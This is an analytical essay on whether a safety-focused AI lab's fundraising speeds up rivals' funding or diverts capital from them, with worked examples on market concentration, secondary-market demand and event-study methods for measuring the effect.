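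Leaders' advantages may also compound, because more users produce more data, which improves the next model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop and finds a tipping point. If new data improves models enough, relative to how quickly old data loses its value, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more efficiently than several. The paper argues that training early models on public data that barely changed favoured competition, while training on human feedback and AI-generated data favours monopoly. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the research organisation RAND concluded in 2024 that the market had relevant characteristics of a natural monopoly. These arguments concern where the market should end up and give little indication of how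 soon it will get there.

The strongest argument for a winner-take-all outcome is that using AI to improve AI, as Anthropic plans to do, could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. So far the leading labs have kept overtaking one another, although AI already writes much of their code. That may only mean that they are all speeding up together, or that the effect is still too weak to separate them. The record so far doesn't rule out a much stronger effect later.

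The evidence against a single winner is more concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By the third quarter it was losing ground to OpenAI. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months. He thinks customers are harder to take away because they build products such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into their work. He puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools sold to businesses at 54%, which is a real advantage but only in one product category.

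Customers also have a strong reason to look for other suppliers. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the home-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. Large buyers may also want to keep several suppliers in business. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government with only one capable AI supplier has no leverage over it.

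The same work seems to overstate its case when it goes on to argue that models have become a commodity, meaning that buyers see little difference between suppliers' models. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while cheaper models were available, so many customers evidently thought the difference was worth paying for.

Measures of concentration vary widely depending on what they count. The usual index adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and a score above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, the index for developers of frontier models was about 490 in 2025, the same as for a market of about 20 equally large developers. But the study measures each developer's share by the number of models it released, and the sample contains 164 models for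 that year, far more than the few leading labs could have produced. When the models are grouped by country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, since nearly all of them came from China and the United States.

Revenue is more concentrated than model releases. Anthropic's revenue was about $67 billion a year when it listed, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. If the two companies were the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 5,100. It would stay above 1,800 unless other companies had at least 40% of sales.

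Axios also thought a winner-take-all market unlikely because most institutional investors would, in effect, buy all the big AI companies. This argument is weaker than it looks, since customers could still choose a single winner even if pension funds owned shares in every lab. Such broad investment matters mainly because it keeps funding the labs that trail the leader while the race is close.

The evidence points to a small group of leading labs that trade places, with a widening gap behind them. To these leaders, the prize looks enormous and no lead looks safe, so winner-take-all forecasts should make them spend more. A newcomer needs something like SSI's claim to a different approach to persuade investors that it isn't too late.

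## When a lab's fundraising takes money from its rivals

Capital diversion is money a lab raises that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. A rival that wants to spend more on frontier AI needs investors, and some of them may have just put their money into Anthropic. Diversion offsets the spillover that critics describe, and if it is larger than that spillover, a safety-focused lab's fundraising leaves its rivals with less money than they would have had.

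### Why investors may have to choose

Many investors have a fixed amount to spend. A venture fund raises money from its backers and invests it over several years, and it can't put the same dollar into both Anthropic and OpenAI. Pension funds and other big institutions have more money, but they often limit how much they hold in one company or sector.

A rising valuation can push an investor over such a limit even if it buys no more shares. Suppose a $40 billion fund limits its holdings in AI labs to 5%, or $2 billion, and it bought $1 billion of Anthropic shares in February 2026 at the $380 billion valuation. In May new investors valued the existing shares at $900 billion, which made the fund's stake worth about $2.4 billion. The fund is now over its limit and can't buy OpenAI shares unless it first sells some of its AI lab shares.

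Venture firms have also traditionally avoided backing direct competitors. They often sit on a startup's board and see its plans, and The Next Web's *Sequoia’s big bet on Anthropic* (2026) explains that staying out of rival companies protected this information. An investor who follows this rule and backs Anthropic won't fund OpenAI, even if the investor has money left.

When a lab's fundraising draws investors away from a rival, the rival may still raise the full sum by accepting a lower price per share.

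### Working out the net effect

The net effect on rivals is the new money that a lab's fundraising attracts to them, minus the money it diverts from them. If a lab raises R, a share d of that would otherwise have gone to rivals, and the signal brings rivals S in new money, then:

net effect = S − d × R

If 30% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026 would otherwise have gone to rivals, the round diverted 0.3 × 65 = $19.5 billion from them. Rivals are better off only if the signal brings them more than that.

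| Share that would have gone to rivals | Money diverted | Net effect if the signal attracts $10 billion | Net effect if it attracts $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | +$10 billion | +$30 billion |
| 10% | $6.5 billion | +$3.5 billion | +$23.5 billion |
| 30% | $19.5 billion | −$9.5 billion | +$10.5 billion |
| 50% | $32.5 billion | −$22.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 70% | $45.5 billion | −$35.5 billion | −$15.5 billion |

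The net effect on rivals is zero when the diverted share, d, equals S ÷ R, and negative when d is higher. If the signal attracts $10 billion, rivals lose out once d passes about 15%. If it attracts $30 billion, that threshold rises to 46%.

Nobody can observe S or d, because both depend on what investors would have done without the round. R is also open to question, because cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the $65 billion earlier. The round itself could therefore divert at most $50 billion, which lowers the break-even point to $15 billion at a diverted share of 30%.

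The total can also hide large differences between rivals. OpenAI might lose $20 billion while several smaller labs gain $5 billion each. Google is the hardest to hurt this way because it can draw on its own profits. It also receives some of the money Anthropic raises, because Anthropic buys computing power from it.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

OpenAI has acted as though it matters whether its investors also fund its rivals. In October 2024, while it was raising $6.6 billion, it asked investors not to fund five companies it saw as close competitors. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) lists them as Anthropic, SSI, Elon Musk's xAI, and two companies that sell AI search tools, Perplexity and Glean. The request was not legally binding and did not cover investments OpenAI's backers had already made.

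In this case a rival tried to keep money from two safety-focused labs, but the mechanism is the same in either direction. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask if it had thought those labs could easily replace the lost investors. It may also have wanted to protect its secrets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the company broadly barred investors from backing rivals in a 2025 sworn statement quoted by The American Bazaar. He said investors who made "non-passive investments" in competitors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information. A non-passive investment usually gives the investor a board seat or some other say in the company.

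The request doesn't seem to have kept rivals from raising money. Weeks later, S&P Global (2024) noted reports that Perplexity was in talks to raise about $500 million. By the following March, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion and SSI had reportedly raised $2 billion at around six times its previous valuation. They might have raised more without the request.

It didn't bind OpenAI's own backers for long either. S&P Global's list of nine investors in the 2024 round includes Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firm Altimeter, all of which now also own shares in Anthropic.

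By 2026 OpenAI was trying to persuade investors instead. That April it sent some of them a note arguing that its early spending on computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had just announced a more powerful model, Mythos. OpenAI evidently thought its existing shareholders might be comparing the two companies.

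### Buyers switching between OpenAI and Anthropic

The most direct evidence of investors choosing one lab over another comes from the secondary market, where employees and early backers sell private shares they already own. In April 2026 the broker Ken Smythe told Bloomberg that institutions were trying to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares and could find no buyers, while buyers had told him they had $2 billion ready for Anthropic (Parmar, 2026, *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers*).

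By July, demand for OpenAI shares on secondary markets had risen again, though Anthropic still attracted five buyers for every two who wanted OpenAI. Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets* reported that OpenAI's valuation in those markets had risen 20% in three months to $933 billion, while Anthropic's had climbed to $1.2 trillion. Some traders were buying OpenAI, now the cheaper of the two, to hedge their investments in Anthropic.

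These swings are weaker evidence of diversion than they first appear. Dave McClure, who runs a fund that buys such shares, blamed OpenAI's bad spring on slower growth, executive departures and Musk's lawsuit, as well as Anthropic's progress. Traders credited the recovery to OpenAI's new models and its coding agent. OpenAI's price also rose during the months when Anthropic raised $65 billion, which would be surprising if that round had left investors with little money for OpenAI.

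Secondary sales also bring no money to the lab. When someone buys an employee's OpenAI shares, the employee gets the cash. A weak secondary market hurts OpenAI mainly by lowering the price it can ask in its next round, and even that effect can be small. OpenAI announced a $122 billion round in March, around the time Smythe was struggling to sell shares worth 0.5% of that amount.

Anthropic's popularity may even have sent buyers to OpenAI. In September the broker Christine Healey estimated that demand for Anthropic shares was three to five times the supply. Buyers generally needed at least $25 million to buy in, compared with $500,000 to $1 million for OpenAI, according to *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026). If demand is four times supply, three quarters of the money can't buy Anthropic shares, and OpenAI is an obvious alternative. However, brokers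 have a reason to exaggerate demand, since they earn money when people trade.

### Investors who back both labs

Investors have largely abandoned the old rule against funding competitors. By September 2026 at least 95 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a PitchBook tally in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a reprint of a New York Times article. They made up about a third of Anthropic's roughly 300 investors and about two fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230. The tally includes some who bought indirectly on the secondary market.

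Sound Ventures, the firm of the Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first to own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already invested in OpenAI when Anthropic pitched to it around 2023, and it asked both chief executives for permission. Much larger firms later invested in rival labs too. Sequoia Capital, which had backed OpenAI since 2021 and also owned part of xAI, joined Anthropic's round in early 2026. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares the approach to buying an index fund.

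Because of this overlap, conflicts of interest divert much less money from rival labs, but investors still have limited budgets. A fund with $1 billion for AI labs might put $600 million into Anthropic and $400 million into OpenAI, but without Anthropic it might have invested the whole billion in OpenAI.

If a fund sets aside money for frontier AI before it picks labs, most of what it gives Anthropic would otherwise have gone to rivals. If Anthropic itself persuades the fund to buy AI shares instead of bonds or property, rivals lose nothing. Many venture firms want to own some of every leading lab, which suggests that they now set the money aside first. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told The New York Times that few large funds want to say they missed both.

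### Money from outside venture capital

Venture firms might once have had to choose between labs, but the labs now raise more than these firms can supply on their own. In 2024 Menlo Ventures couldn't put as much as it wanted into Anthropic from its ordinary funds, so it raised $750 million from many smaller investors through a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up for a single deal. Thrive Capital did the same for OpenAI. Much of that money might not otherwise have gone to a frontier lab.

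Bigger sums came from sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chip makers. When Anthropic and OpenAI were both raising money in early 2026, City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* reported that Singapore's GIC and the investment firm Coatue were leading Anthropic's round, while Japan's SoftBank was discussing investing up to $30 billion in OpenAI. The two labs were relying on different investors for their largest sums. Suppliers such as Nvidia, which gain customers by investing, increase the capital available to several labs at once.

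Lenders further enlarge the pool of capital available to AI labs. When a cloud company borrows to build data centers for a lab, the money can come from bond investors who would not buy shares in a private startup.

These sources lower the diverted share, though by how much is guesswork. Suppose that $20 billion of the $50 billion in new pledges in May came from investors who would otherwise have given half of it to rivals, and the other $30 billion from investors who would have given them a tenth. The round then diverted 10 + 3 = $13 billion, or 20% of the $65 billion. Rivals would gain $2 billion on net if the round's signal attracted $15 billion to them, and lose $3 billion if it attracted $10 billion.

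Going public adds another group of buyers. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June 2026 that the cost of training models was pushing AI companies towards the stock market, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Most small savers can't buy OpenAI shares directly, so those who buy Anthropic's take little money from OpenAI today, but they could take more from OpenAI's eventual public offering. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that investors who can buy Anthropic will want OpenAI only at a heavy discount, since OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's.

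A listing can also free up money for rivals. Anthropic's early backers usually have to wait some months before selling, but after that they can invest the proceeds elsewhere. If they sold $50 billion of shares and put a tenth of that money into other labs, rivals would get $5 billion that new shareholders had spent on Anthropic's shares.

### What a new listing does to competitors' shares

Research on public offerings gives some idea of how much money might be diverted, at least among listed companies. *IPO Peer Effects* (Aghamolla and Thakor, 2021) cites three earlier studies that found existing companies suffer when a competitor goes public. One of them, by Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010), found that competitors' share prices fell after an offering and their operating performance then got worse. Investors moving their money is only one possible reason. The newly listed company also has more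 cash to compete with, which would hurt its rivals even if no investor sold shares in them.

When rivals' performance changes after a company goes public, the offering may not be the cause. Companies like to go public when their industry is doing well, and such periods often end soon afterwards. Spiegel and Tookes (2020), in *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, built a model of competition within an industry to separate the two explanations. They found that most of the changes came from industry trends that also lead companies to list, though some offerings did make the newly listed company a stronger competitor.

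Braun and Larrain's *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (2009) tested the effect of extra supply more directly, using 254 offerings in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002. Each raised more than $20 million and was the only one of that size in its country that month. They theorized that an investor who buys the new shares has less need for other shares that tend to rise and fall with them. They sorted each country's shares into up to 17 industries and ranked the industries by how closely they usually move with the new company's industry, using US data so that local events wouldn't distort the ranking.

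In the month of the offering, the most similar industries fell by 0.51% relative to their national market, while the least similar rose by 0.15%. The gap of 0.66 percentage points did not reverse in the following month, so investors probably weren't just selling shares temporarily to raise cash. The effect was, if anything, slightly stronger without the new company's own industry, which makes it unlikely that the results simply reflect direct competition or news about that industry.

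A fall of 0.66% would take $6.6 billion off the market value of a $1 trillion company, but the company would lose no cash. Braun and Larrain thought a single offering would be too small to matter in a market like the United States. The average offering in their sample was 0.25% of its national market, compared with 0.01% for Google's in 2004. Anthropic's $93.5 billion offering was much larger relative to the market than Google's. If US shares are worth around $80 trillion, it was about 0.12% of the market, roughly half the study's average. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) warned in October that a run of such giant listings could bring too much stock to market.

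Two studies from China reached opposite conclusions. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* suggests that when the authorities suspended new listings, investors expected existing companies to benefit because similar ones could no longer list. This fits the idea that new listings divert money from existing companies. However, Li and Zhang (2021), cited in *Industry Spillover Effects of IPOs in The Saudi Stock Market*, found that competitors' shares rose when a company in their industry went public. Investors who couldn't get enough of the new shares seem to have bought the competitors' instead, much as buyers shut out of Anthropic may have turned to OpenAI.

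### When one company's listing prompts another

A company may also try to raise more money because a competitor has just done so. Aghamolla and Thakor studied this among drug developers, whose direct competitors they could identify precisely by matching companies working on treatments for the same diseases. In an average quarter, a private company had a 0.31% chance of going public. If a direct competitor had gone public in the past year, the chance was 0.44%, about 40% higher.

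Good news about a disease could lead several companies to list at about the same time, so the researchers used chains of companies to account for this. Suppose company A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C work on unrelated diseases. News about C's disease shouldn't affect A directly, so if C's listing makes B more likely to list, and A then becomes more likely to list too, B's decision is probably the reason. The result held up in this test.

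Drug companies that went public after a competitor seem to have done so more from fear of falling behind than because of anything they learned. If the competitor had shown them how to price their shares, one would expect them to complete their offerings faster or raise more, but they didn't noticeably do either. They responded to companies still developing drugs for the same disease, but not to those with a drug already on the market. A competitor's venture funding round had a similar effect only when it was relatively large.

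Frontier labs resemble these drug developers in some ways, since they spend heavily on research and worry that rivals will beat them. If labs behave the same way, a $65 billion round gives rivals a strong reason to try to raise money. If the pool of investor capital is fixed, several labs raising at once would mostly drive down the share price each could get, but a growing pool could fund them all.

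This is hard to test with Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic notes that OpenAI confirmed its confidential filing with the US regulator in June 2026, the same month that Anthropic submitted its draft. Companies prepare such filings for months, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether either lab was responding to the other.

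## How to separate the signal from general enthusiasm for AI

OpenAI announced $122 billion of funding in March 2026, the month after Anthropic announced $30 billion. Anthropic's round may have helped OpenAI raise the money. But investors were keen on AI for many other reasons, and OpenAI might have raised just as much if Anthropic had raised nothing.

### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of a claim or funding round on rivals' fundraising is the difference between what they raised and what they would have raised without it, with everything else, including products and interest rates, unchanged. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers have to estimate it.

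Researchers also have to decide whether to compare a public funding round with a secret one or with no round at all. Suppose rivals raise $50 billion in the three months after Anthropic announces a round. They would have raised $44 billion if Anthropic had raised the same money in secret, and $49 billion if it had raised none. The signal brought rivals $6 billion, but the round also diverted $5 billion from them, for a net gain of $1 billion. Researchers need the $6 billion figure to study what investors learn from the round, and the $1 billion figure, which would be much harder to detect, to study whether Anthropic's fundraising speeds up the race.

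### Other reasons rivals raise more

Good products and growing revenue can help every lab raise money at the same time. An investor who backed OpenAI after Anthropic's February round may have been reacting to the revenue figures in the announcement rather than to the round itself.

Companies also try to raise money when the market is good. Dina (2026), in *Zhipu share sale*, reports that the Chinese lab Zhipu was considering a multibillion-dollar share sale in June 2026, the month after Anthropic's $65 billion round. But Zhipu's shares had risen 2,000%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 model had just gone offline, which left customers looking for an alternative. Anyone who looked only at the timing might attribute Zhipu's opportunity to Anthropic's funding round, when it came partly from Fable 5 going offline.

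Other labs' fundraising can also influence a safety-focused lab's. Anthropic raised its $65 billion two months after OpenAI announced $122 billion, so it may have been responding to OpenAI. Announcement dates can't confirm this, because they can come long after the deals. The Japanese investor SoftBank agreed on February 27 to put $30 billion into OpenAI, weeks before OpenAI announced the whole round (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*).

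Leaks are another problem, since investors react to news when they first hear it. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share. Investors had known the proposed range of $70 to $78 for eight days, and Parekh describes how talk of the valuation had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before that. The only real news on November 18 was that the price was 6% above the top of the range and that the offering had grown from 825 million shares to 980 million.

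Suppose a completed round makes a rival's shares worth 5% more than they would be if the round failed, and investors already think the round is 80% likely to succeed. The rival's price then rises by only about 1% when the lab announces it:

(1 − 0.8) × 5% = 1%

A researcher who looked only at that day would miss four fifths of the effect.

Unrelated news can also arrive on the same day. On August 21, 2026, shares in Zhipu rose 10.4% and shares in its competitor MiniMax rose 11.9%. Bloomberg had just reported that Anthropic expected its public offering to match or beat SpaceX's record. But Securities Times' *尾盘，港股千亿巨头拉升，啥情况？* (2026) also mentioned that a national computing platform had begun offering Zhipu's newest model and that MiniMax had launched a design tool. Investors can't tell from the closing prices how much each piece of news contributed.

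### The reflection problem

Even if every funding date were exact and there were no other news, data on how much each lab raised may not reveal whether the labs influence each other. Manski (1993) calls this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. It arises when a researcher tries to infer from the behaviour of a group's members whether the group's average behaviour affects each of them. Similarly, a person and their reflection move together, and someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from the movements which caused the other.

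Suppose frontier labs raise an average of $20 billion a year. Perhaps investors think the labs' products justify $20 billion each and ignore what other labs raise. Or perhaps they think the products justify only $10 billion, and add 50 cents for every dollar the average lab raises:

10 + 0.5 × 20 = $20 billion

The two explanations fit the data equally well, but in the second, half of the money comes from the labs' influence on each other. If a lab's products justify *P* dollars of funding and investors add *b* dollars for each dollar the average lab raises, average funding is *P* ÷ (1 − *b*). A researcher who can't measure *P* can't work out *b*, and more data of the same kind won't help.

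Manski also showed that the researcher has to know in advance which group people compare themselves with, because their behaviour alone won't reveal it. Investors in SSI might look at Anthropic's valuation, or only at other labs without a product. A researcher who assumes the wrong group can find an influence that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

Researchers can separate the signal from general enthusiasm for AI by finding something that changes one lab's fundraising without directly changing its rivals' prospects. Unexpected funding news comes fairly close, provided nothing else happens at the same time.

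### An event study of funding news

In an event study, researchers measure how share prices react in the hours or days after a piece of news. General enthusiasm usually builds over months, so a short window leaves most of it out. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the standard method, which could work like this for funding news:

1. Find the first public report, including leaks, and the first trading session in which investors could react to it. Anthropic published its S-1 on a Monday in the United States, so Zhipu's shareholders in Hong Kong could first respond on Tuesday. If the timing is unclear, use a window of two days.
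2. Choose the rivals and the controls before looking at their returns. Zhipu and MiniMax are useful rivals because AI models are their main business. Alphabet and Amazon are poor ones, since they own Anthropic shares and sell it computing power. Good controls are companies that usually respond to the wider market as the rivals do, but don't compete with frontier labs, supply them or invest in them.
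3. Use earlier trading, typically 120 to 250 days of it, to estimate how each share normally moves with the market. This period should end before the first leak.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The result is the abnormal return.
5. Average the abnormal returns over many events, and test whether the average is too far from zero to be chance.

The formula for the abnormal return is:

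AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return in the window and M is the market's. In the third step, researchers estimate α, the share's average return when the market is flat, and β, how strongly the share responds to the market. Suppose α is 0.1%, β is 1.5, the market rises 1% and the rival's shares rise 6%. The expected return is 0.1% + 1.5 × 1% = 1.6%, so the abnormal return is 4.4%. If the controls have an average abnormal return of 1% on the same day, the rival outperformed them by 3.4 percentage points.

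MacKinlay tried the method on 600 earnings announcements by 30 large US companies. When profits beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the shares rose an average of 0.965% more than expected that day. The standard error, which measures how much such an average varies by chance, was 0.104%, so the average was about nine times its standard error. A ratio above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

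Sorting news by how it compares with expectations matters as much as the formula. MacKinlay separated good surprises from bad ones because they would otherwise have partly cancelled out. A study of funding news should likewise compare each valuation with what investors expected. A $2 trillion listing would have been good news in November 2026, when investors expected about $1.4 trillion, but not in August, when some of them expected at least $2 trillion.

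Researchers should also fix the length of the window before they see the prices. Anyone who looks for large price moves near an event will usually find some, whether or not the event caused them. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) took the windows for R1 and the later Chinese model Kimi K3 from market commentary. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27. Taboga acknowledges that the window's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

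The most relevant rivals are hard to study this way. Zhipu and MiniMax listed only in January 2026, so they had little trading history when Anthropic announced its February round. When trading history is short, MacKinlay's fallback is to assume that a share moves one for one with the market, which is risky for shares this volatile. OpenAI has no listed shares, so Taboga used futures on its eventual share price, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga warned that thin trading and an unusual mix of traders may limit how informative their prices are.

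### Why an AI index can hide the effect

Comparing a rival's shares with an index of AI shares, instead of the whole market, can remove general enthusiasm for AI, but it can also remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for. If Anthropic's news raises the entire AI sector, the index rises too, and the researcher subtracts that rise from the rival's.

Suppose a rival's shares rise 4% on the day of a funding round. The table compares the two ways of calculating the rival's abnormal return, leaving out the small α term.

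| | Compared with the broad market | Compared with an AI index |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's return | 4% | 4% |
| Index's return | 0.2% | 3% |
| Rival's usual sensitivity (β) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Expected return | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Abnormal return | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure is much too low if Anthropic's round caused the rise in AI shares, and the 3.7% figure is much too high if Nvidia published excellent results that morning. Researchers can report both as a rough range, though the range could still mislead if some of the day's news pushed AI shares down.

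Comparing rivals with an AI index shows only whether they gained more than other AI companies did. Leaving labs, their suppliers and their investors out of the index would make the comparison cleaner, but few large AI companies would remain.

MacKinlay warns of a similar mistake in the third step. If the days used to estimate a share's normal return include the event, the event affects both the normal and the abnormal return. This could easily happen with Anthropic's public offering, because news about it came out for months.

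### How many events a study needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent events they need is about:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ effect)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the abnormal return, a measure of how much it varies from day to day. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rival whose shares vary by 8% a day and an average effect of 2%:

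N = 7.84 × (8 ÷ 2)² ≈ 125

MacKinlay's calculations agree. With the same ratio of effect to volatility, 120 events give 78% power and 140 give 84%.

| Average effect on the rival's shares | Events needed if the shares vary 8% a day |
|---|---|
| 1% | 500 |
| 2% | 125 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 10% | 5 |

Anthropic and SSI have had only four major funding events between them since Zhipu and MiniMax listed, far fewer than 125. With four events, the smallest effect that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 11%. Adding leaks and filings might bring the total to a few dozen, but many would concern the same public offering, so they wouldn't be independent.

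A small study can also overestimate an effect. With ten events and a true effect of 2%, researchers would get a significant result only about 12% of the time. The average would have to be at least 5% to be significant, so any significant positive estimate would be at least two and a half times the true effect. Researchers could conclude little from a result that isn't significant, because they would usually get one even if the effect were real.

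Studying more rivals adds limited information because their shares tend to move together. If the abnormal returns of two equally volatile rivals have a correlation of 0.6, averaging them cuts the number of dates needed from 125 to about 100. Even with very many such rivals, researchers would need about 75 dates.

Longer windows capture more of the effect of leaked news but add noise. Using three days instead of one triples the variance and raises the number of events needed to about 375. In MacKinlay's example, a 1% effect on 50 shares that each vary by 2% a day has a 94% chance of being detected with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

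Researchers could choose less volatile shares instead. If a company's share price varies by only 2% a day, eight events are enough to detect a 2% effect. But shares this stable usually belong to large companies with many other businesses, so another lab's funding round is unlikely to move them by 2%.

Model releases are more frequent than funding rounds but still give researchers few events to study. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by others. It finds that groups of shares that usually respond strongly to AI news do better around major releases than groups that respond weakly. Groups of shares vary less than single shares, so the study needs fewer events than the table suggests. The finding is also a reason to exclude funding news that arrives in the same week as a major model release.

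### Private rivals

Most of the labs that critics worry about have no daily share price, so researchers have to study their funding rounds instead. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a similar group that the event shouldn't affect.

Suppose Anthropic's private rivals raise an average of $1 billion each in the year before a big Anthropic round and $1.8 billion in the year after. Over the same period, the average for a control group of robotics companies rises from $500 million to $700 million, or 40%. If the rivals' average would also have risen by 40% without the Anthropic round, it would have reached $1.4 billion, so the estimated effect of the round is $400 million per rival. If it would have risen by $200 million, as the control group's did, the estimated effect is $600 million. Researchers should decide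 which assumption is more sensible before they see the results.

Both versions assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the round. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed parallel. Both versions also assume that the round didn't affect the controls. The comparison would understate the effect on rivals if the round made investors keener on robotics, and overstate it if the round led them to move money from robotics to AI labs.

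The size of a round is only one possible outcome. Researchers could also compare:

- the price per share, relative to the company's previous round or its revenue
- the time from the first investor meetings to the close of the round
- the number of investors and the average amount each one puts in

*The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) shows why it helps to look at several measures of investment. Where enforcement was weaker, venture investment in a start-up fell by 27% of its average yearly level. Each round had 7.7% fewer investors, and the average investor put in 13.5% less over the year. A similar breakdown for AI labs could show whether a signal brings in new investors or leads existing ones to invest more.

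The time a funding round takes to close would be a particularly good measure of investors' eagerness, but labs rarely say when they started raising money. Some rounds will also be open when the study ends, as OpenAI's was in early December 2026. Leaving those rounds out would make fundraising look faster than it was.

Good controls are scarce in small industries. *Identifying An IPO's Impact on Rival Firms* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2016) gives the example of five companies with market shares of 5%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If one of the 20% companies goes public, the other is a natural comparison, but the 40% company has no good match. OpenAI also lacks a good match, because the only companies of similar size and purpose are the ones whose influence on it researchers want to measure.

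One solution is to forecast each company's results with a model of competition and then compare the forecast errors. Suppose the model predicts that the company under study will lose 2 points of value, but it loses 5 while a control company loses 10. The company did worse than expected, even though a simple comparison with the control would suggest that the event helped it. The method depends on the model's accuracy, and nobody has a well-tested model for frontier AI.

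Researchers need to count failed rounds as well as completed ones, but funding databases mostly record successes. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), for instance, relies on a database of publicly announced rounds. Suppose three of Anthropic's rivals would raise $2 billion each regardless of Anthropic's round, and the round helps two weaker rivals raise $500 million each when they would otherwise have raised nothing. The total rises from $6 billion to $7 billion, but the average completed round falls from $2 billion to $1.4 billion. Researchers who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's round had hurt its rivals' fundraising.

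The most convincing studies of private funding use an outside shock, a change that investors and startups didn't choose. Ewens and Chen (2025), in *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration*, used a rule that restricted US banks from investing in venture capital. Venture firms that were one standard deviation more exposed to the rule raised funds that were 20% smaller, and startups' funding and valuations fell. The rule wasn't a response to the startups' prospects, so it is a more believable cause of changes in funding than a funding round whose timing a lab chose.

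Henry (2023), in *The competitive effects of IPOs on industry rivals*, predicted which public offerings would go ahead using an outside influence, the Nasdaq stock market's returns after a company files. Companies are more likely to complete an offering if the market does well in that period. On average, the offerings had no effect on rivals' sales growth, profitability or valuation after three years, though rivals with little cash or a lot of debt did worse than their peers.

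This approach is less promising for frontier labs, because a rising Nasdaq also makes it easier for their rivals to raise money. A better shock, such as a paperwork problem at the regulator, would delay only Anthropic's fundraising. If rivals then raised less than expected, general enthusiasm would be a poor explanation.

*Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?*, a Bank of England working paper, observes that little is known about how private companies influence each other while they raise money. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) study how venture investment in a business area changes after a technology startup there is bought. Researchers could use a similar design for areas in which Anthropic competes, such as coding tools.

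### Similar rivals and surprise leaks

General enthusiasm should raise every AI company's share price roughly in proportion to its exposure to AI. If Anthropic's news has an effect of its own, the share prices of companies that resemble Anthropic should move differently from those of equally exposed companies that don't. Researchers could score each rival on how much its products, customers and business description overlap with Anthropic's, then test whether the score predicts its abnormal return.

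Taboga's figures for Kimi K3, which another Chinese lab released in July 2026, show how large such differences can be. Zhipu fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while the more diversified Alibaba and Tencent, which also build AI models, lost 0.7% and 1.3%. This fits the idea that investors feared for companies with little to sell besides a model. But in those same days companies reported earnings, chip shares fell more widely, and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran, so Taboga doesn't treat the declines as effects of the release, or even as upper limits on those effects.

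*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares groups of companies over three-day windows around AI news in early 2026, including an Anthropic announcement. It finds that investors distinguished between business models rather than selling every company that AI might threaten. The same design could separate Anthropic's close rivals from other AI companies, though it would need enough events.

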